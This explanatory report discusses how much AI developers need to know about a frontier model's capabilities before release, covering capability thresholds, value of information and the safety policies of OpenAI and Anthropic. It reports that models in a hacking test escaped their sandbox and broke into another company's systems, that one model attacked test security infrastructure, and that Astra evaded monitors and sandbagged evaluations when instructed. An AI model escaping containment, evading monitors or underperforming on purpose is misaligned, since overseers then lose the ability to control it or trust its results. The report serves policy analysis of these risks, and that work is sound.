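# How much must be known about an AI model's capabilities to decide whether to release it

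## What a decision to release an AI model needs to know

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. It gains its abilities through training on a very large body of data, and its developer discovers many of them by testing the model afterwards. The testing is never complete, but at some point the developer has to decide whether to release the model in the ordinary way, release it with strong safeguards, give access only to selected users, or hold it back. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how much anyone has to know before making that choice.

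OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in its own rules. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. After more testing, OpenAI reported on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Two days later, it released Astra with training to refuse harmful requests and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. For advanced security work, it planned to give access to a small group of testers first. OpenAI's approach therefore combined the second and third options.

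OpenAI has also used the fourth option, which prompted the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. People inside the companies disagree about how often developers should use it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, and that some want to reserve future models for internal use. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of the disagreement among staff than of what the models can do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an incident at OpenAI supports that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into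 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, opens with this incident.

### Which facts bear on the choice

Most facts about a model, such as whether it writes good verse, are irrelevant to the decision to release it. According to the CSIS primer, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Even an alarming skill, such as explaining uranium enrichment, may matter less than it seems to, because the model doesn't supply centrifuges or uranium. A developer therefore needs to know what harm the model could contribute to, who might attempt it, what those people already have, which obstacle the model removes for them and which obstacles remain. The same model can be of little help to a novice but considerable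 help to a state programme that lacks only the expertise. It may also help defenders, which counts in favour of release.

Evidence for a release decision needs to address the right obstacle to misuse, as two results from biology show. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. The first result alone would probably persuade someone to restrict the model, while the second alone might not. But the laboratory trial used mid-2025 models, so it offers only weak reassurance about later ones.

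### Basic concepts

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some feasible way of using it. Its *tendency* (many papers write "propensity") is what it is inclined to do in a given situation. To measure one such tendency, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking test and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attempted this in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking than Sol.

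A model's capabilities and its behaviour both matter for release. A model that stays within its instructions during testing is less likely to cause harm on its own, provided that it behaves the same way outside the test. But a user who means harm will look for a way around the model's inclinations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offers the rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Under that rule, a good record of behaviour cannot cancel a dangerous capability. It can still support the case for release, since the paper also calls for very strong assurance about behaviour before such a model is deployed.

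A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, where the task is to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the model scored 100%. The test could not measure ability beyond a perfect score, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material beforehand. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Testers in biology cannot test the harmful task as directly. They use a *proxy task*, a safe stand-in such as the written virus protocol, and have to judge how much they can infer about the harm itself from success at the stand-in.

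Results also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a test of finding and exploiting a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. After a project called Naptime built better software around it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and Barnett and Thiergart think later models may need less help of this sort, though they call the prediction very uncertain.

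A *capability threshold* is a level of a named capability at which a developer or regulator requires a set response. A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also crosses the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A model at the lower level, "High", must have adequate safeguards before deployment. At Critical, the duty begins during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Under this kind of rule, the required response depends only on which thresholds the model has crossed, even if a model further past a threshold is more dangerous.

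A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because they set the acceptable level of risk directly. An AI company could limit how far a release may raise the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. But nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably, so Koessler et al. recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

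*Safeguards* are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access and protection against theft. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters, monitors and account restrictions have to handle the requests that the model fails to refuse. If the safeguards work, the developer needs less exact knowledge of what the model can do, but it needs evidence about the safeguards instead. That evidence also has limits. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

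### Three kinds of ignorance

Testers who look for a dangerous capability and find nothing may have tried too few times. If a model succeeds at a task once in twenty independent attempts on average, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. A tester who stops there will report finding nothing, while an attacker who makes a thousand attempts should expect around fifty successes. Naptime also shows the effect of repeated attempts, with GPT-4 Turbo going from 71% on the first attempt to 100% with several. This kind of uncertainty is the easiest to deal with, because testers can calculate its size from the number of trials and reduce it by running more.

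Running more trials does not reveal a *latent capability*, one that the model has but that the elicitation so far has not brought out. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance significantly. Repeating the older prompts a thousand times would have produced a very precise estimate only of how well the model performed without that technique. Better elicitation is the remedy, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled method for telling whether they have brought out the best a model can do.

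A model might also hide a capability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected, though largely in tests where the company had instructed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not whether it ever does so unprompted.

An *unlisted capability* is one that has no test or threshold because nobody named it in advance. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, from hacking and deception to building new AI systems, and described the list as incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart give the hypothetical example of a language model, trained partly on genetic data, that identifies biological threats human experts have missed. Developers do expect surprises. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts further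 transformative capabilities from coming models, says he does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Elicitation is of limited use here because testers need some idea of what they are trying to elicit. Open-ended exploration and monitoring after release may find such a capability, but possibly after somebody else has.

### How thresholds entered policy

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities before, during and after training, and again after release. The proposal concerned harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. OpenAI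 published its Preparedness Framework that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Some companies had revised their policies by then.

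According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, governments have since turned parts of this practice into legal duties. The EU did so through its AI Act and the accompanying code of practice, and California did so through Senate Bill 53, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Four positions

No serious author in this debate asks for a complete account of what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues want tests to cover as many plausible routes to extreme harm as possible, but they accept that researchers cannot foresee or simulate every scenario. Authors disagree about how much a developer may leave unknown before release, and about what should make up for it. They give four main answers.

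- Thresholds fixed in advance: it is enough to know on which side of a few named lines a model falls, provided that the developer settled the lines and the responses beforehand, an approach that Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out on behalf of the industry.
- Fuller characterisation: developers need an account good enough to predict how a model will perform on tasks that nobody has tested, because a short list of lines leaves out whatever its authors failed to think of.
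- Limits on general capability: developers should agree not to pass certain levels of a broad measure until they can understand and monitor their models better, and Pachocki proposes basing the limits partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.
- Strong safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out: tests can prove that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so the burden of proof falls on the developer, and their earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024) would halt development altogether where a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

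## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

Most companies that build frontier models have adopted thresholds fixed in advance, at least on paper. METR and the Frontier Model Forum have promoted the approach, and so did Holden Karnofsky. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes him as one of the originators of the idea of a responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its own rules.

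The case for fixing thresholds in advance can hold even if the thresholds describe a model poorly. It depends on the claims that a release decision rarely requires a good description and that a company judges danger better before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

### What information about a model is worth

The *value of information* is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to improve a decision. It equals the expected loss from the best choice available now minus the expected loss from choosing after the answer is known. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, the value is zero.

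Suppose a developer can release a model in the ordinary way or with strong safeguards. The safeguards prevent any harm but bring a loss of 10, in a unit that covers money, delay and reduced usefulness. Ordinary release brings no loss if the model is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected loss from ordinary release is 1,000*p*, which is less than 10 only when *p* is below 1%. If the developer initially believes that *p* is 5%, the expected loss from ordinary release is 50, so without further evidence the developer should use the safeguards.

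Now suppose the developer has a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test clears 5 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the safe ones, so a cleared model has a 5 in 765 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.65%. That is under 1%, so the developer can release cleared models in the ordinary way. The loss is 10 for each of the 235 flagged models and 1,000 for each of the 5 dangerous models cleared. The total is 7,350, or 7.35 per model, which is 2.65 less than without the test.

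If the test catches only 80% of dangerous models, it clears 10 of them along with the same 760 safe ones. A cleared model then has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough that the developer should still use safeguards. The test has no value because its result never changes the decision. A developer that skipped safeguards on cleared models would lose 12.3 per model, more than if it had never run the test. The test has value only if it catches more than about 84.6% of dangerous models.

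| Dangerous models caught | Risk after a clean result | Best response to a clean result | Expected loss | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.30% | Strong safeguards | 10 | 0 |
| 84.6% | 1.00% | Either | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.65% | Ordinary release | 7.35 | 2.65 |
| 100% | 0% | Ordinary release | 2.40 | 7.60 |

*In every row the test clears 80% of safe models.*

A test that never erred would cut the loss to 0.5, because the developer would use safeguards only on the 5% of models that need them. Knowledge about the model can therefore be worth at most 9.5 in this example. A reliable yes or no on whether the model needs safeguards would be worth that much, and a complete account of its abilities would be worth no more, because the other details wouldn't change the decision.

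A developer with more options needs more thresholds, but not many. Suppose the safeguards prevent only 90% of the harm, and the developer can also hold the model back at a cost of 60. Ordinary release is then best when *p* is below about 1.1%, release with safeguards is best from there up to 50%, and holding the model back is best above that. These three options need two thresholds, roughly like OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

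The same arithmetic makes the position more demanding than it first looks, because whether a test is good enough depends on how likely danger was before testing. With the test that catches 90%, a clean result no longer justifies ordinary release once that probability passes about 7.5%. As models improve and the probability rises, the same test can be good enough for one generation but not for the next.

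The developer also has to know how good its test is. If it thinks 80% and 90% are equally likely, acting on the test lowers the expected loss only to about 9.8, barely better than not testing. Finding out which figure is right before relying on the test would lower it to about 8.7. Research into why tests miss dangerous models is then worth several times as much as the test itself. The 1,000 in the example also represents only a harm that somebody has already thought of.

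Anthropic met a version of this problem in February 2026. In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, the company had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer in the worked example would likewise apply the costly response to every model once a clean result no longer brought the risk below 1%.

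### Deciding before the results arrive

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to respond in a set way if a stated condition is met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-made one as a pair of measurable levels: a level of risk, often a test score, that acts as the trigger, and a level of protection that the company must have in place once a model reaches the trigger. If the company cannot provide the protection, it should pause development or deployment until it can. One commitment in Anthropic's earlier policy, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, required a higher standard of safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

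A company that waits for the results before setting a threshold will be under pressure to release the model. By then it has paid for the model, rivals are close behind, and the results are probably ambiguous enough to support a generous reading. If it wrote down a threshold a year earlier, it has to admit either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it is moving the threshold. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when standards weaken.

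AI developers also have less room to learn from mistakes than older dangerous industries did. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by studying accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible, and capabilities could arrive before anybody has built the safeguards for them. Stelling and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum on "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A company that has decided which safeguards it would need at the next capability level at least knows what to start building.

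Conditional promises are also politically attractive. They demand little until their condition is met, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what should happen if that condition is met. Anthropic hoped that its policy would spread to other companies and then into law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, and to a fair extent it did. By December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements*. The EU's code of practice now calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

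All of this assumes that the company keeps the commitment when it begins to hurt.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. Transformer reports that the company will keep the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

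One of several reasons Anthropic gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the available tests in biology could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, so the thresholds were a poor basis for public agreement. Another reason was political. The company had hoped that its example would lead to legislation or a treaty, but Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, told Transformer that this "hasn't materialized as of yet".

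The reason that attracted the most attention was competition. Anthropic argued, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the worked example, if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on the market, much of the harm will happen whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic's release adds only 100 in expected harm instead of 1,000, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%, and a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous is released as usual, though it is no safer than before. Every other company can make the same calculation about Anthropic's releases, which is why Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. A pledge with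 this exception also lapses under competitive pressure, when it is most needed.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the change, and his reason is more damaging to the case for advance commitment. According to Transformer, he argued that the old promises had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, with little benefit to safety. The threshold was supposed to protect the company's judgement from its commercial interests. But if crossing it triggers an expensive response, the people who assess the model have a reason to conclude that it falls just short. In the worked example's terms, the commitment lowers the share of dangerous models that the test catches. This account of Karnofsky's argument is second-hand, and he was defending the new policy, although the admission is unflattering.

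Critics accepted some of this reasoning but still thought the loss serious. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the logic sound on its own terms but objected that Anthropic said it "cannot" commit alone to certain practices when "will not" would be more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the first part of his review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited the company with announcing the change before it broke the old promise in practice. He still considered it a broken promise that people had relied on, and one that makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. In the second part, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM, for *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, that the company had said from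 the start it would need to revise the policy rapidly.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with target dates. Karnofsky argued that people do better with goals they can reach, and there is a little evidence for this, though it comes from one goal that Anthropic chose and assessed itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company gave itself until January 2027 to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It reported success in October 2026.

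### What happened at the next line

The new policy kept some thresholds, but Anthropic soon began editing one of them. The company would cross it if AI's contribution doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Version 3.0 expressed this as fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, and described the change as minor. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August list another update to this threshold and one to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for each edit, but the company was adjusting the threshold while its models were approaching it, and committing in advance was supposed to prevent the temptation to do that.

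The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated that the figures in that version implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading her colleagues' wider study of the acceleration at Anthropic, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold by then (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

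Nobody thinks danger jumps between 1.97 and 2. METR's own estimate of the recent speed-up was also about two, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3, so no measurement now available could show which side of the line Anthropic was on. Defenders of thresholds can reply that any rule must draw a line somewhere, and that extra information is most valuable when a decision is this close. But in saying so they concede that a developer near the line needs much more than a yes-or-no answer.

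On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner's newsletter, which he writes with the help of a bot, quotes the company's filing with the American securities regulator. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A week earlier, in the same filing, it had acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Acting on a forecast is a sensible response to that problem, since benchmark results arrive only after the research is over. But it makes the decision harder to check, because the filing did not identify the future models or the size of the expected acceleration.

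The response to meeting the threshold was also less definite than the phrase "if-then" suggests. Under its policy for this stage, Anthropic intends to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security research. It recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

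Nevertheless, Anthropic did choose to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that at the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had made clear in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and the delay is evidence that a developer can hold back without a rule that forces it to. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy. The company also chose how long to delay, and its 14-day waiting period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended.

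### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's record is more favourable to thresholds, at least in part. In August the company paused some of its expensive work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, a threshold set well before Astra existed. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue the affected training runs until the runs met the new requirements.

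On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also said that the break-in at Hugging Face was only one of the reasons for the wider tightening of its safety practices.

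The changes that OpenAI described in August all made its rules stricter, although the timing looks bad because a company that rewrites its rules as a model reaches them is again judging under pressure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing, became mandatory for reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A company that chooses safeguards according to a model's capability level will under-protect any model it places too low, however firmly it has committed to the safeguards for each level.

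OpenAI had revised the framework before, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described that revision as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as reducing them enough. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but noted that the sections on safeguards mostly left out how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. It concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. The April version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, so both companies' rules contain an exception that depends on what competitors do.

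As of late November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite, so the newest version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the one from 15 April 2025. Anthropic's newest version of its policy is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. OpenAI has meanwhile added requirements that do not depend on capability thresholds alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met these standards.

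### How independent graders rate the frameworks

Two companies are a small sample, and both have attracted more scrutiny than the rest. Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and gave higher marks to firm promises than to phrases such as "we may consider".

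Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores do not only reflect an impossible standard. On average, the companies did worst at identifying risks and at deciding how much risk is acceptable. No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The case for thresholds most needs outside support in these two areas, because a threshold only covers dangers that have been listed, and someone has to define what it is meant to protect.

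The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. In the most striking case, xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version. The hacking results of its Grok 4 model exceed the draft thresholds. Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, when it amended a footnote in its policy so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover any sophisticated insiders. The previous wording had excluded only those working for a state.

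These grades measure written policies, so a company that ignored a good policy would still score well. The researchers could tell whether a company had a threshold, but not whether it was in the right place. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its framework, from before the company dropped its pledge to pause. The ranking is less reliable than the researchers' general conclusion that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as promises to which outsiders can hold it.

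Legislation could change that. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still writes the framework, and it can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin described it as weaker than Anthropic's main policy and as having no binding provisions on internal use. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate document for its legal duties, stating that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators based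 inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself.

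## How capability thresholds are set and tested

Someone has to decide where to set a capability threshold and how to tell when a model has reached it, whether a company or a legislature imposes it. Usually, the developer picks an outcome it wants to prevent, describes how a model could help bring it about, and looks for the step where that help would matter most. It then states how much capability would be too much, chooses safe tasks to stand in for the dangerous one, sets the score at which it will act, and decides what it will do then.

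### From an outcome to a capability

The outcomes people have chosen differ widely in scale. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's 2025 biology threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", while Anthropic's and OpenAI's specified the weapon but not the number of victims. The choice affects how many models the rule will cover, since poisoning the people in one building takes much less skill than starting an epidemic.

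The next step is to describe how the model could lead to the outcome. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides this route into three parts: the setting in which the model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. One route might combine a public chatbot, a malicious novice, and the ability to find the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol. The laboratory calls an intolerable outcome a red line, and a concrete scenario that could lead to one a yellow line, which serves as an early warning.

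Most routes to an attack have several steps, and help with some of them raises the chance of success far more than help with others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test separately whether a model can help with ideas for a weapon, getting materials and equipment, design and troubleshooting, and release, and whether it can do the research by itself. Suppose an attack takes four independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of three but only a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work. The novice's overall chance is one in 800. A model that made one of the easier steps certain would double that overall chance, while a model that raised the chance of completing the laboratory work to 20% would multiply the overall chance by 20, to one in 40.

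The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. A state programme with trained virologists gains little from an explanation of cell culture, but it might gain a lot from a design for a new pathogen. Microsoft's framework therefore considers the attacker's skill and the weapon together, giving the same "High" rating to a model that helps an expert with a novel weapon and to one that helps someone with a general scientific education make a known weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies fully agree only on the need to measure how much a model helps people with little skill.

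### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A developer could set a limit on risk instead of capabilities, as aviation regulators do. For biological attacks, it would need to estimate how many people would attempt one, what share of them would get useful help from the model despite its safeguards, how much that help would raise their chance of success, and how often somebody would stop them in time. Even if the high estimate for each were only ten times the low one, the combined estimates could differ by a factor of 10,000. The annual risk might then be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model met a limit of one in a million.

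Aviation regulators have records of past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum says that AI developers lack such records, that AI may fail in new ways, and that the result depends on how society responds. Capability thresholds require much less information, because the developer tests what the model can do without estimating the number of attackers. Computing power is even easier to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it a poor guide to danger that should only be used to choose which models to examine more closely.

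The number of attackers still affects where a capability threshold should be set. A developer that sets its biology threshold at the point where a model significantly helps novices has assumed something about how many novices want to make a weapon and how far other obstacles will stop them. The developer makes these assumptions once, when it sets the threshold, so testers don't have to revisit them. But the assumptions aren't visible in the threshold itself, which makes it harder for anyone else to know why it was set there.

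Better forecasts would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The earlier worked example set the harm from a dangerous release at 1,000 and the burden of safeguards at 10, so the developer needed safeguards once the probability of danger passed 1%. Someone who put the harm at 5,000 would want safeguards once the probability passed 0.2%. These two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about its release. The developer also collects the revenue, while much of the danger falls on people who never agreed to it, some of them in countries with no say over the company. Other people would lose out if the developer held the model back, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to find.

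Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political judgement. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says that setting risk thresholds involves "normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among everyone involved. It says companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These involve the same trade-offs but don't require anyone to state them.

### How companies word the level

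The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biology thresholds in May 2025. OpenAI's wording comes from its April 2025 framework, which is still its newest. Anthropic has since rewritten its whole policy and updated its threshold for novel weapons, so its rows below describe the earlier version. Google DeepMind's row also dates from May 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
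|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic scientific or technical education | Obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Online resources of 2023, with funding and up to a year |
| Anthropic, higher | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Develop such weapons far more easily, for example through new designs | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
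| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or let the model complete the whole production cycle | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few resources | Use scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, greatly raising their ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |

The lower thresholds closely resemble one another, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as an emerging consensus. But the agreement is partly just in the wording, because each threshold depends on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "material", and the forum accepts that developers must use their own judgement about what it means. Two companies could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one company could describe that as a tripling and the other as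 an increase of two percentage points.

A threshold also needs a baseline, because the danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available now, which lets danger build up in small steps. If each new model makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the best tools already available, no single release looks significant, but after 17 releases the novice is five times as likely to succeed as at the start.

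A fixed baseline year, such as OpenAI's 2021 or Anthropic's 2023, prevents this. Eventually, though, every new model passes the threshold easily, and the comparison no longer helps a developer judge whether a particular release makes matters worse. The Frontier Model Forum regards the right baseline as an open question. A sensible developer would probably measure against both the fixed year and the present, using the first to decide how strong its safeguards should be and the second to estimate what the release would add.

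### Proxy tasks and the safety margin

The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which the Frontier Model Forum matches to the bottlenecks. Written tests and sample laboratory tasks show what a model knows and can do by itself. Red-teaming, in which biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model, shows whether it can produce or judge ideas for a weapon. An uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, is the best guide to what novices could achieve. The forum says that no single result is likely to be conclusive, and that it is unclear which combination would be.

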